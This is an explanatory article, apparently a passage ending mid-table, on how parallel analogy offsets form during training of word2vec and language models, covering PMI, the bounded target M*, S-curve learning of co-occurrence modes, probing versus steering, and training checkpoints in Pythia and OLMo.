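# How parallel concept structure forms during the training of word embeddings and language models

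## What is parallel concept structure, and how can its formation be observed?

A word embedding is a list of numbers, often a few hundred, that a model assigns to a word during training on text. The numbers act as coordinates that place the word at a point in a space, and subtracting one word's coordinates from another's gives the offset between them. In many trained embeddings, the offset from *man* to *woman* is close to the offset from *king* to *queen*, and the offset from *France* to *Paris* is close to the one from *China* to *Beijing*. Embeddings have parallel concept structure when word pairs that differ in the same concept have nearly equal offsets, so that the four words in two such pairs form roughly a parallelogram.

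The word2vec model made the effect famous in 2013. Its training objective does not include analogies. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, stress that the ability to complete them emerges on its own as the model learns which words occur near each other. Large language models have something similar. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list gender, plurals, translation and the country–capital relation among the concepts for which researchers have found a direction in LLaMA 2, a language model from Meta. To learn how such a direction forms, one has to study training rather than the finished model, starting with the statistics of the text.

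### Co-occurrence and its patterns

Slide a window of, say, ten words along a text and count which words share it. These counts are the co-occurrence statistics. Common words share windows with everything, so the counts need a baseline. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, write P(i, j) for the probability that words i and j appear together in a window, and P(i)P(j) for what that probability would be if words fell into the text independently. The logarithm of the ratio is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

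PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

If two words each make up one word in a thousand, chance alone would produce the pair once in a million draws. A pair that occurs eight times in a million has a PMI of log 8, about 2.1. If it occurs once in a million, its PMI is 0, and if it is rarer than that, its PMI is negative. A pair that never occurs has a PMI of minus infinity. The target matrix M* in a simplified version of word2vec avoids this problem because it uses a bounded relative of PMI.

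PMI values for a whole vocabulary form a square table. Here is one for four words, with invented numbers:

| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| woman | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| king | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| queen | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The words' royalty scores, in the order of the table, form the column (−1, −1, 1, 1). Multiplying the table by this column gives the same column, doubled. A column that is only stretched by this multiplication is an eigenvector of the table, and the stretching factor, here 2, is its eigenvalue. The gender scores (−1, 1, −1, 1) are another eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1. An eigenvector of a co-occurrence table is therefore a pattern of scores, one for each word in the vocabulary, and its eigenvalue is the strength of that pattern. An eigenvector and its eigenvalue together make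 up a mode.

Real vocabularies have thousands of modes, and the strong ones tend to be topics. Karkada and colleagues trained word2vec on two billion tokens of Wikipedia and found the words closest to each leading direction of the embeddings. The first direction corresponded to biography (*jones*, *scott*, *gary*, *frank*), the second to government (*government*, *council*, *national*), and the third to geography (*adjacent*, *located*, *built*). By the hundredth direction, the words had no obvious theme.

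### Two kinds of model

word2vec gets from co-occurrence to embeddings without ever writing out the table. It starts from random vectors and works through the text pair by pair. When two words share a window, a training step raises their inner product (multiply matching coordinates and add up), which pulls the two vectors together. For two words drawn at random, the step lowers the inner product and pushes them apart. With enough dimensions, the inner products that minimize the training loss would equal the PMI values, up to the weights that the method puts on different pairs. In practice Karkada and colleagues used 200 dimensions for 10,000 words, so the embeddings had room for only part of the table.

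A transformer language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Each token starts as an embedding from a lookup table and passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to the vector. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines the hidden state at a layer as the token's input embedding plus the outputs of all layers up to and including that one. To predict the next token, the model compares the final vector λ(x) for the context x with an output vector γ(y) for every candidate token y. In the notation of *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023), the probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)).

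A transformer therefore has an input vector for *king*, an output vector, and a hidden state for each layer in each context. Parallel structure could be present in one of these and absent in another. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear structure is well defined only if it specifies the model, the location inside it, the concept and the test data.

### A parallelogram with numbers

In a simple two-dimensional example, rank runs roughly left to right and gender bottom to top, with *man* at (1, 1), *woman* at (1, 3), *king* at (4, 1) and *queen* at (4, 3). The offset from *man* to *woman* is (0, 2), the same as from *king* to *queen*. Adding the first offset to *king* completes "man is to woman as king is to what?", because (4, 1) + (0, 2) = (4, 3), which is exactly the position of *queen*.

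In real embeddings, the analogy arithmetic almost never lands exactly on a word, so the nearest word is taken as the answer. Suppose *princess* is at (3, 3), one unit from the landing point. If *queen* moves to (4.5, 2.5), the offset from *king* to *queen* turns by about 18 degrees and *queen* is 0.71 units from the landing point. It is still the nearest word, so the analogy still counts as solved. If *queen* moves further, to (5, 2), the offset has turned by a total of 45 degrees, the distance is 1.41, and the answer becomes *princess*. The parallelogram distorts gradually, but the score changes from right to wrong in one step, so tracking only the score during training would show only the sudden change.

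### Readable, parallel, effective

Researchers who call a concept "linear" in a model may mean that its offsets are parallel, that a probe (a simple linear classifier or regression trained on the model's internal vectors) can predict the concept, or that moving the vectors along some direction changes the model's output accordingly. Park and colleagues distinguished these meanings and proved that they are linked under a suitable choice of geometry, given assumptions about how freely concepts vary. Lee and colleagues point out that these theorems cover only the last layer. In other layers, a concept can have some of these properties without the others.

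A probe can read a concept from word vectors even when the offsets between word pairs are not parallel. For example, suppose *man* is at (1, 1), *woman* at (3, 3), *king* at (4, 1) and *queen* at (2, 3). A probe that uses only the second coordinate, with a boundary at 2, classifies the gender of all four words correctly. But the offset from *man* to *woman* is (2, 2) and the offset from *king* to *queen* is (−2, 2), so the two are at right angles. Adding the *man*-to-*woman* offset to *king* gives (6, 3), which is four units away from *queen*.

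Neuroscientists detect this with a test they use on brain recordings. In *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, Bernardi et al. (2020) fit a linear decoder on some conditions and then test it on conditions held out of the fitting. In this example, a probe fit on *man* and *woman* alone would naturally use the direction (2, 2), which gives *king* and *queen* identical scores. It misses the one axis that both pairs share, which the probe fit on all four words found.

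The gap can be far wider in hundreds of dimensions. Suppose every male–female offset is the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and a private vector of length 3, and that the private vectors are perpendicular to the shared vector and to one another, as random vectors in high-dimensional spaces nearly are. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they have the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. In this example, the cosine between any two offsets is only 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, but a probe along the shared vector separates every pair by the same margin.

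A model may not use a direction that a probe can read, since later layers may ignore it. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) studied a probe for truthfulness in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the model's hidden state into many separate features. Removing features that both the probe and the model used flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases. Removing equally large sets of features that mattered only to the probe flipped it in 6% of cases, and removing random features flipped it in 1%.

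Even when a concept can be both read from a model's hidden states and used to change its output, the best direction for reading may not be the best for changing output. For example, suppose the average true statement and the average false one differ by (1, 1), but statements of each kind scatter three times as widely along the first coordinate as along the second. The best reading direction divides each coordinate of the difference by its variance, which makes it proportional to (1/9, 1). Pushing a hidden state in that direction moves it almost entirely along the second coordinate, although true and false statements differ equally in both. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions ranging from the plain difference of averages to this variance-adjusted direction. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three recent models, holding the disturbance to unrelated text fixed. In 59 of 60 combinations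 of layer, model and concept, the best direction for reading was not the best for changing output, and directions closer to the plain difference of averages worked better for changing output. For matched word pairs, that difference is the average offset. Parallel offsets may therefore matter more for steering a model than for reading it, though the experiment did not test word pairs.

### What the standard measurements can hide

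Analogy accuracy is the share of analogies for which vector addition gives a vector closest to the right word. It can be high for reasons that have little to do with offsets. Tests conventionally exclude the three words in the question as answers. When Linzen (2016) allowed them in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, the nearest word was the starting word (*king*, in the example above) 93% of the time. For plurals, ignoring the offset and choosing the starting word's nearest neighbor gave the right answer 70% of the time. Accuracy also depends heavily on which questions the test includes. Lee and colleagues cite GloVe, another embedding method built on co-occurrence, which scored 75% on one analogy test and under 30% on BATS, a larger one.

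The average cosine between offsets measures parallelism directly, but it can be well above zero even for mismatched pairs. Countries occupy one region of the space and capitals another, so the offset from any country to any capital points in roughly the same direction, even from *France* to *Beijing*. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, measured this effect in word2vec by shuffling the partners within each BATS relation. Their pairing consistency score measures how well the cosines of true pairs separate from those of shuffled pairs, where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

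| Type of relation | Average cosine, true pairs | Average cosine, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection (plurals, verb forms) | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Encyclopedic (capitals, animal sounds) | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |

Inflectional relations have real but loose parallel structure. Most of the apparent parallelism in encyclopedic relations comes from where the two groups of words are located in the embedding space. This is sobering because country-capital pairs are so often used to illustrate parallel structure.

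Transformers add another difficulty, because their training objective does not fix the cosine between nearly parallel offsets. Park and colleagues show that one can stretch the space of output vectors in any direction and shrink the space of context vectors to compensate, without changing any prediction. For example, the offsets (0, 2) and (1, 1) have a cosine of 0.71, but stretching the second axis tenfold raises it to 0.995. Offsets that are exactly equal stay equal after stretching.

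Probe accuracy is the share of cases in which a probe correctly predicts the concept from the model's vectors, but it can reflect what the probe memorized. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, while a small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The neural network was therefore much better at memorizing labels, even though the two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task. Park and colleagues add that a probe can pick up correlated concepts. If French text were mostly about men, for example, a probe for gender would partly detect French.

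### Checkpoints

Observing how structure forms requires checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. Researchers can train their own word embeddings and save checkpoints as often as they like. Language models are expensive to develop. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, estimate that developing their 32-billion-parameter model cost about $2.75 million in computing time. Research on how structure forms in language models therefore depends on the few developers who publish checkpoints.

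Studies of this kind most often use Pythia, a set of 16 models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for studying how language models change during training. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. One model of each size was trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other on a version with near-duplicates removed. Each model trained for 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens each. There are 154 checkpoints per model: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps.

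| Pythia step | Tokens processed | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 million | 0.0007% |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 0.36% |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 21 billion | 7% |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 100% |

The checkpoint at step 0 is a useful baseline because anything a probe can read from its random weights was not learned in training. All eight models in each set received the same text in the same order, so a difference between a small and a large model at the same step cannot come from the data. The data and code are public, so researchers can also rerun part of the training with altered text. Biderman and colleagues reran the last 7% and the last 21% of training with most pronouns made feminine, and the models' scores for gender bias on a targeted benchmark fell.

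OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is the newer counterpart to Pythia. Ettinger and colleagues released Olmo 3 in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters, along with its training data and all intermediate checkpoints. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about twenty times as many as Pythia's. Researchers now often use both families, but they can miss changes that happen between the checkpoints they choose. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses no Olmo 3 checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000, but uses ten from Pythia in that range. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) samples several families roughly every 20 billion tokens. At that spacing, Pythia's first 9,500 steps fall between two consecutive samples.

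## Why does word2vec learn concept directions one after another?

Karkada and colleagues slightly simplified word2vec and derived a formula for how the simplified model trains. The formula gives the embeddings at every moment of training from the text's co-occurrence statistics and the size of the starting weights, so it can replace most of the checkpoints for word2vec. The word vectors all start close to zero. They spread out along one direction, then later along another, until the model has used all its dimensions. Each direction corresponds to one mode of a co-occurrence table, and the model learns stronger modes earlier.

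### The cost of one word pair

Training in word2vec raises the inner product x of two words that share a window (a positive pair) and lowers it for two words drawn at random, each as often as it occurs overall (a negative pair). A positive pair costs log(1 + e^(−x)), which falls as x rises, and a negative pair costs log(1 + e^x), which falls as x drops. On average, words i and j contribute this much to the loss:

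P(i, j) log(1 + e^(−x)) + P(i)P(j) log(1 + e^x)

The original word2vec stores two vectors per word, one for when the word is at the center of a window and one for when it is a neighbor. Karkada and colleagues use a single vector for both roles (tied weights), and their results cover only this version. With tied weights, a word's inner product with itself is its squared length, which cannot be negative even if the word almost never appears twice in one window.

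If the model could choose x separately for every pair, setting the derivative to zero would give e^x = P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j)), so the best x would be the PMI. Levy and Goldberg derived this in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014) and concluded that word2vec implicitly factorizes the PMI table, meaning it approximates the table's entries by inner products of short vectors. If training uses k negative pairs for every positive one, the target becomes the PMI minus log k.

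The derivation requires enough dimensions to fit every entry. With 200 dimensions for 10,000 words, a model has 2 million adjustable numbers for about 50 million separate entries, so it cannot fit them all exactly. Levy and Goldberg pointed out that the loss penalizes an error on a frequent pair more than the same error on a rare one. This makes word2vec a weighted factorization, which is much harder to solve exactly than an unweighted one. Their result does not determine which errors the model makes.

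Levy and Goldberg tried an unweighted substitute for word2vec. They replaced the negative entries in a PMI table with zeros, then factorized the table. The substitute did slightly better than word2vec on two tests that compare word vectors with human judgments of similarity. On about 7,100 grammatical analogies, such as *good* is to *best* as *smart* is to *smartest*, word2vec reached 62.7% and the substitute 44.8%, each at its best setting. Levy and Goldberg suspected that word2vec did better on the analogies because of its weighting.

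### Completing the square

Karkada and colleagues approximated the loss and then solved the approximate problem exactly, with the limit on dimensions in place from the start. Training begins with short vectors, so every inner product x starts near zero, where a parabola fits the cost of a positive pair closely:

log(1 + e^(−x)) ≈ log 2 − x/2 + x²/8

Each x is a sum of products of two weights, so x² is of fourth order in the weights, and using the parabola amounts to a fourth-order expansion of the loss around zero. At x = 1 the parabola gives 0.318 and the true cost is 0.313. At x = 3 the parabola gives 0.318 again, while the true cost has fallen to 0.049. The parabola is lowest at x = 2, so a positive pair in the simplified model pulls x toward 2. A negative pair pulls it toward −2.

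The best x for a pair of words lies somewhere between the two. To find it, double both parabolas and drop the constants, which leaves

P(i, j)(x²/4 − x) + P(i)P(j)(x²/4 + x)

Now write G for the sum P(i, j) + P(i)P(j) and D for the difference P(i, j) − P(i)P(j), and complete the square:

(G/4)x² − Dx = (G/4)(x − 2D/G)² − D²/G

The last term does not contain x, so training cannot affect it. What remains is the squared distance between x and 2D/G, and 2D/G is the pair's entry in the target matrix M*:

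M*(i, j) = 2 [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / [P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

The entry is the excess of real co-occurrence over chance co-occurrence, divided by the average of the two.

The factor G still makes errors on frequent pairs expensive. The word2vec loss has room for extra weights on individual pairs, and Karkada and colleagues set them to 1/G, which cancels the factor and makes every pair count equally. With the word vectors as the rows of a matrix W, the table of all inner products is WWᵀ, and the total loss is

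L = ¼ ‖WWᵀ − M*‖² + constant

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Training the model now means factorizing a table that anyone can compute from the text in advance.

The original word2vec program already moves toward equal weighting by evening out word frequencies. It randomly skips occurrences of very common words. If a word makes up 6% of the text, for example, the program keeps only about 15% of its occurrences. It also draws negative pairs from a flattened version of the word frequencies.

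### M* as a bounded PMI

Dividing the top and bottom of M* by P(i)P(j) turns it into a function of the ratio r = P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j)), whose logarithm is the PMI. The result is 2(r − 1)/(r + 1), which equals

M* = 2 tanh(PMI/2)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is nearly a straight line around zero and flattens out at −1 and 1. M* is therefore close to the PMI when the PMI is small, and it always stays between −2 and 2.

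| How often the pair occurs, relative to chance | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −∞ | −2 |
| 1/1,000 as often | −6.91 | −2.00 |
| 1/8 as often | −2.08 | −1.56 |
| Half as often | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| As often | 0 | 0 |
| Twice as often | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 8 times as often | 2.08 | 1.56 |
| 1,000 times as often | 6.91 | 2.00 |

M* and the PMI agree unusually well near zero. Karkada and colleagues write the PMI as M* plus M*³/12 plus higher powers, with no squared term, so halving a small PMI value cuts the difference between them by a factor of about eight.

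### Where training ends

By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best unweighted approximation of a table in d dimensions keeps only its d strongest modes. Inner products of tied vectors can only reproduce modes with positive eigenvalues, but this restriction is not a problem in practice. For the 10,000 most common words in Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues counted 4,795 modes of M* with eigenvalues of zero or more, and their model could represent only 200.

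A word's coordinate along a mode is its score in the eigenvector times the square root of the eigenvalue λ, with the eigenvector scaled so that its squared scores add up to 1. If M* is the four-word table from the previous section, the royalty mode has eigenvalue 2 and the gender mode has eigenvalue 1. After scaling, each word's score in either mode is ½ or −½. The four words then form a rectangle, with *man* at (−0.71, −0.5), *woman* at (−0.71, 0.5), *king* at (0.71, −0.5) and *queen* at (0.71, 0.5). A model with a single dimension would keep only the royalty coordinate and give *man* and *woman* the same position.

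The loss depends only on inner products, so it is the same for this rectangle and any rotated copy. In a trained model, the royalty direction therefore need not line up with any single coordinate axis. Rotation doesn't change lengths or angles, so it doesn't affect whether offsets are parallel. Later work on the shape of concepts starts from this answer, including *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) and *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026).

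### The S-curve

To get from the end point to the path, suppose that training takes tiny steps and that each step uses the whole text. The weights then change at the rate

dW/dt = ½(M* − WWᵀ)W

where the unit of time depends on the learning rate. Suppose also that every mode already has its own direction in the embedding space. Let v be the strength of a mode in the embeddings, meaning the sum over all words of their squared coordinates along its direction. The matrix equation then splits into a separate equation for each mode:

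dv/dt = v(λ − v)

Biologists use the same equation for a population with a limited food supply. While v is small, it grows in proportion to itself, at the rate λ. As v approaches λ, growth slows down and stops. If the starting strength, or starting variance, is s², the solution is

v(t) = λ / [1 + (λ/s² − 1) e^(−λt)]

This is an S-curve, and it reaches half its final height at a time of about

t ≈ (1/λ) ln(λ/s²)

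The 1/λ in front affects the timing far more than the λ inside the logarithm. For example, three modes with eigenvalues of 10, 5 and 1, all starting at s² = 0.0001, reach half strength at times of about 1.15, 2.16 and 9.21. The next table gives each mode's strength at those times as a share of its final value.

| Time | λ = 10 | λ = 5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 50% | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| 2.16 | over 99.9% | 50% | 0.09% |
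| 9.21 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 50% |

When the strongest mode has reached half its final size, the next one is still very small. All three modes have been growing since training began, but exponential growth from a tiny start is hard to notice for a long time, and small differences in growth rate lead to large differences in when each mode reaches its final size.

As a result, the loss falls in steps. Each mode that the model has not learned contributes λ²/4 to the loss, so the three modes together contribute 31.5 at the start, 6.5 after the model learns the strongest one, and 0.25 after it learns the next. At time 4, the embeddings effectively have two dimensions, however many the model allows, and are almost the same as the final embeddings of a model with only two. Karkada and colleagues use this equivalence to study training without running it. They truncate M* to different numbers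 of modes and treat the results as successive moments in training.

In the four-word example, with the same s², royalty reaches half strength at time 4.95 and gender at 9.21. At time 6.5, *man* and *king* are 1.38 apart, close to their final distance of 1.41, while *man* and *woman* are only 0.25 apart, far from their final distance of 1. The offsets from *man* to *woman* and from *king* to *queen* are parallel throughout, since both run along the gender direction, but at this point they are still short. An analogy test on a large vocabulary could easily miss them, because many other words would be less than 0.25 apart.

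The steps separate more cleanly when the starting weights are smaller. A mode takes about 4.4/λ to climb from 10% to 90% of its final strength, whatever its starting point, which is 0.44 for λ = 10 and 0.88 for λ = 5. Smaller starting weights lengthen the wait before this climb but not the climb itself. With s² = 0.01, the two modes reach half strength only 0.55 apart, so their climbs overlap. With s² = 10⁻²⁴, they reach it 5.6 apart, and the loss has a long plateau between the climbs. The weights can't start at exactly zero, because then they would never change.

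Word2vec learns modes with similar eigenvalues at nearly the same time. At s² = 0.0001, a mode with an eigenvalue of 4.9 reaches half strength 0.04 time units after one with an eigenvalue of 5, a small fraction of the time either takes to grow. Word2vec therefore learns directions one at a time only when their eigenvalues are well apart.

### How random weights line up with the modes

Real training starts from random weights, when no direction in the embedding space belongs to any mode. But while the weights are tiny, WWᵀ is even smaller, so the rate of change is close to ½M*W. Each training step then approximately multiplies the weights by the identity matrix plus a small multiple of M*, which stretches the strong modes more than the weak ones. Numerical programs use this kind of repeated multiplication, called the power method, to find the leading eigenvectors of a matrix.

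In the three-mode example at time 0.5, the mode with λ = 10 is already about 12 times as strong as the one with λ = 5 and 90 times as strong as the one with λ = 1, but it has reached only 0.15% of its final strength. The embeddings align with the leading pattern long before they have grown enough to reduce the loss noticeably.

Other researchers had analyzed this early phase in related problems. *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning* (2021) studies how to recover a matrix from indirect measurements, and in its experiments the first steps of gradient descent were practically identical to those of the power method. *Gradient descent in matrix factorization* (2023) attributes the head start of strong modes to the fact that a cubic term in the update is negligible while the weights are small.

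Besides alignment with the leading mode, the S-curve requires each mode to have its own direction, perpendicular to the others, but random starting directions always overlap a little. Karkada and colleagues calculated that the overlap between two modes increases while the stronger one is growing, then shrinks toward zero. The peak squared overlap scales as (s²)^(1 − λ₂/λ₁), where s² is the starting variance and λ₁ and λ₂ are the larger and smaller eigenvalues. For eigenvalues of 10 and 5, the power is ½, so starting with a hundredth of the variance cuts the peak to a tenth. For 5 and 4.9, the power is 0.02, and the same change cuts the peak by only 9%. Modes with nearly equal eigenvalues can therefore keep overlapping for a while at any practical starting scale.

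Karkada and colleagues proved that the S-curves hold when the starting weights already line up with the modes. Their derivation for random starting weights is not fully rigorous. They drop terms that become small as the starting weights shrink, solve the remaining equations, and check that the dropped terms stay small in the solution. They expect that suitable bounds on those terms would complete the proof, but they do not derive these bounds.

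### An older curve in a new place

The S-curve goes back to *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which studied deep linear networks. The layers of these networks only multiply their inputs by weights and add the results, so a single layer could compute the same function as the whole stack. Training is still nonlinear, because the layers' weights multiply one another. The paper found that a network with one hidden layer learns each mode of the correlation between inputs and outputs along an S-curve, in a time inversely proportional to the mode's strength. This explains the long plateaus and sudden drops in the error of such networks.

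Their exact solution assumed uncorrelated, equally strong inputs, which engineers produce with a preprocessing step called whitening. It also assumed starting weights already aligned with the modes, although their simulations from small random weights followed the formula closely. For word2vec, Karkada and colleagues assume nothing about the statistics of the text except that M* has enough positive eigenvalues. Weighting pairs equally takes the place of whitening, and they suggest that word2vec's flattening of word frequencies is roughly the text equivalent of whitening images. They also handle random starting weights in a model with far fewer dimensions than words, and they know of no earlier derivation for this case.

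Levy and Goldberg's PMI result gives the target of a model with unlimited dimensions, but not the errors that a smaller model makes. Factorizing M* shows those errors by giving the embeddings of a model with 200 dimensions, and the S-curves show the order in which the model learns the dimensions.

### The test on Wikipedia

All of this is exact for a simplified model, so it matters how closely that model resembles word2vec. Karkada and colleagues trained both models on the same 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200-dimensional embeddings. They used only articles of at least 500 tokens and counted words up to 32 positions apart as neighbors.

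Word2vec, the simplified model and the formula gave similar curves for how the embeddings spread along each direction over time, roughly matching in timing and height. This held both for word2vec's usual starting weights, where the spread along each direction (s, the square root of the starting variance) is about 0.1, and for much smaller ones, where it is about 10⁻¹². The formula assumes tiny steps, training on the whole text at once and vanishingly small starting weights. These assumptions seem to matter little here, since the curves were similar even though the real training took finite steps on random batches of word pairs.

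The simplified model's directions also matched those of word2vec. In both models, the first three corresponded to biography, government and geography. The 11th, 12th and 13th directions of word2vec were about warfare (*combat*, *enemy*, *artillery*), training (*skills*, *competitions*, *studying*) and Britain, and they were the 10th, 11th and 12th in the simplified model. The simplified model's 100th direction, whose closest words included *doctor*, *bar*, *disc* and *oregon*, had no recognizable theme either.

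Karkada and colleagues then scored five sets of embeddings on a standard analogy test and two word similarity tests. Two sets came from training. The other three came from directly factorizing M*, the PMI table, and the positive PMI table, in which zeros replace the negative entries. Each factorization weighted all entries equally.

| Embeddings | Analogies solved | Similarity (MEN) | Similarity (WordSim353) |
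|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Simplified model | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Factorization of M* | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Factorization of positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Factorization of PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

The similarity scores are correlations with human rankings. Positive PMI does about as well as word2vec on them, as Levy and Goldberg had found, and falls short only on the analogies. The analogy scores do not measure parallel offsets alone, because they exclude the three question words as answers. But all five were scored the same way, and the gap between 66.3% and 50.6% is too large to dismiss. The test covers only 53% of the original analogy pairs, since the others contain words outside the 10,000.

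Factorizing M* involves no training. It took about ten minutes on a consumer graphics card, while the trained embeddings in the table took 12 hours each. The factorization scores within two points of word2vec on the analogy test, which is good evidence that the leading modes of M* already contain most of the structure needed to do well on it.

This result also bears on Levy and Goldberg's suspicion about weighting. The factorizations of M* and positive PMI both weight every pair equally, yet their scores differ by almost 16 points, so the difference comes from the choice of table. Unequal weights may account for part of word2vec's 1.7-point lead over M*, but word2vec does not need them to do well on analogies.

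### Why factorizing PMI does so badly

Embeddings from PMI solve only 8.4% of analogies, while those from M* solve 66.3%, even though PMI is the exact optimum of the word2vec loss and M* is the optimum of an approximate loss. The problem starts with pairs that rarely or never occur together. A factorization with equal weights minimizes squared errors, so entries with large absolute values dominate it. A pair that occurs a thousandth as often as chance has a PMI of −6.91, and ignoring it adds 47.7 to the squared error. A pair that occurs twice as often as chance has a PMI of 0.69, and ignoring it adds 0.48. The first pair therefore counts about a hundred times as much as the second, compared with nine times as much with M*.

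Extreme entries are also unreliable. Suppose a pair of words would occur together five times in the whole text by chance. Whether it occurs once or never makes little difference to what we can learn about the words. Going from one occurrence to none lowers M* from −1.33 to −2, while it lowers the PMI from −1.61 to minus infinity, which a program has to replace with a finite number before it can factorize the table. A model with 200 dimensions then uses much of its capacity to fit such accidents.

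Such differences barely affect the word2vec loss. For a negative pair, lowering the inner product from 0 to −5 reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.007, and lowering it from −5 to −10 reduces the loss by less than 0.007 more. In a squared-error factorization with a target of −10, an inner product of −5 adds 25 to the loss. Karkada and colleagues describe the region around the PMI optimum as extremely wide and shallow, so that gradient descent is still far from the optimum after any realistic training time. Finding the optimum and then reducing it to 200 dimensions therefore gives the wrong embeddings, whereas with M* the limit on dimensions applies throughout.

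Replacing negative entries with zeros removes the infinities, which explains why positive PMI does so much better than PMI. It also erases the difference between words that appear together less often than chance and words that are unrelated. Levy and Goldberg defended this for judgments of similarity, since people easily associate *Canada* with *snow* but rarely think of *Canada* and *desert* as a negative match. They noted that grammar is an exception, since verbs, for example, share a strong tendency not to follow words like *the*. Many analogies in the standard tests are grammatical, so the lost information may well explain part of the remaining gap to M*, though neither team tested this.

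### What unequal weights do to the order

Real word2vec weights word pairs unequally, so its modes do not grow quite independently. With equal weights, the remaining error, M* − WWᵀ, keeps the eigenvectors of M* throughout training because the learned part, WWᵀ, is built from those same eigenvectors. Each mode therefore grows without affecting the others. Unequal weights multiply the entries of the error by different numbers, and the resulting matrix generally has different eigenvectors, so growth along one mode affects the others.

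In another experiment, Karkada and colleagues separated the effects of their two main simplifications. They trained 150-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 20,000 words on 41 million tokens of news and other American English text. Replacing the loss with parabolas hardly changed the growth curves until late in training, when word2vec's weights kept growing and the modified version's leveled off. The modes separated cleanly because of the equal weighting. Without it, word2vec's modes mixed mildly but still appeared in the same overall order.

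Karkada and colleagues can still work out where training ends if each word has its own factor and a pair's weight is the product of its two words' factors. For arbitrary weights, they can give neither the end point nor the path. The general weighted problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently as the tables grow. The claim that actual word2vec learns the modes of M* in order therefore rests on the close match in experiments. These were modest in scale and did not include other embedding methods such as GloVe.

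The expansion is not specific to words, and Karkada and colleagues also apply it to SimCLR, a method that trains an image model to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture. If the model's output depends nearly linearly on its weights, the loss again reduces to a factorization, and learning again follows S-curves. This would explain why researchers had seen SimCLR models learn in steps when training started from small weights.

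Most of the leading modes in Wikipedia are topics, so the order in which word2vec learns the modes doesn't directly give an order for concepts such as gender or tense. Karkada and colleagues found that an offset such as the one from *going* to *went* depends mainly on a handful of modes, no one of which is enough to produce it. Such an offset forms over several steps as word2vec learns these modes, and the later modes add noise to it.

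## Why do the leading co-occurrence patterns make word offsets parallel?

An embedding made from the strongest modes of a co-occurrence table need not contain any parallelograms. The offsets from *man* to *woman* and from *king* to *queen* are equal only if, in every mode that the embedding keeps, the score changes by the same amount in both pairs. A royalty pattern meets this condition because the score does not change within either pair. A pattern that gives *man* and *queen* a score of 1 and *woman* and *king* a score of −1 does not, because the score falls by 2 from *man* to *woman* and rises by 2 from *king* to *queen*. Word2vec would learn this second pattern too if it were strong enough, so such patterns must be weak in the statistics of the text. Korchinski and colleagues have a simple model of why they are weak.

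### Words as lists of attributes

The model represents each word as a list of binary attributes, such as royal or not royal and feminine or masculine, written as 1 and −1. This is based on the idea from psychology that people characterize a word by a list of features. Each attribute multiplies the co-occurrence ratio r = P(i, j) / (P(i)P(j)) by its own factor, regardless of the other attributes. In the symmetric version of the model, both values of an attribute are equally common. The factor is then 1 + s if two words agree on the attribute and 1 − s if they disagree, where s is the attribute's strength, between 0 and 1.

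Suppose royalty has strength 0.6 and gender 0.5. *Man* and *woman* agree on royalty and disagree on gender, so their ratio is 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8, which means that they share a window 80% as often as chance would predict. The same rule fills in the whole table:

| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| woman | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| king | 0.6 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
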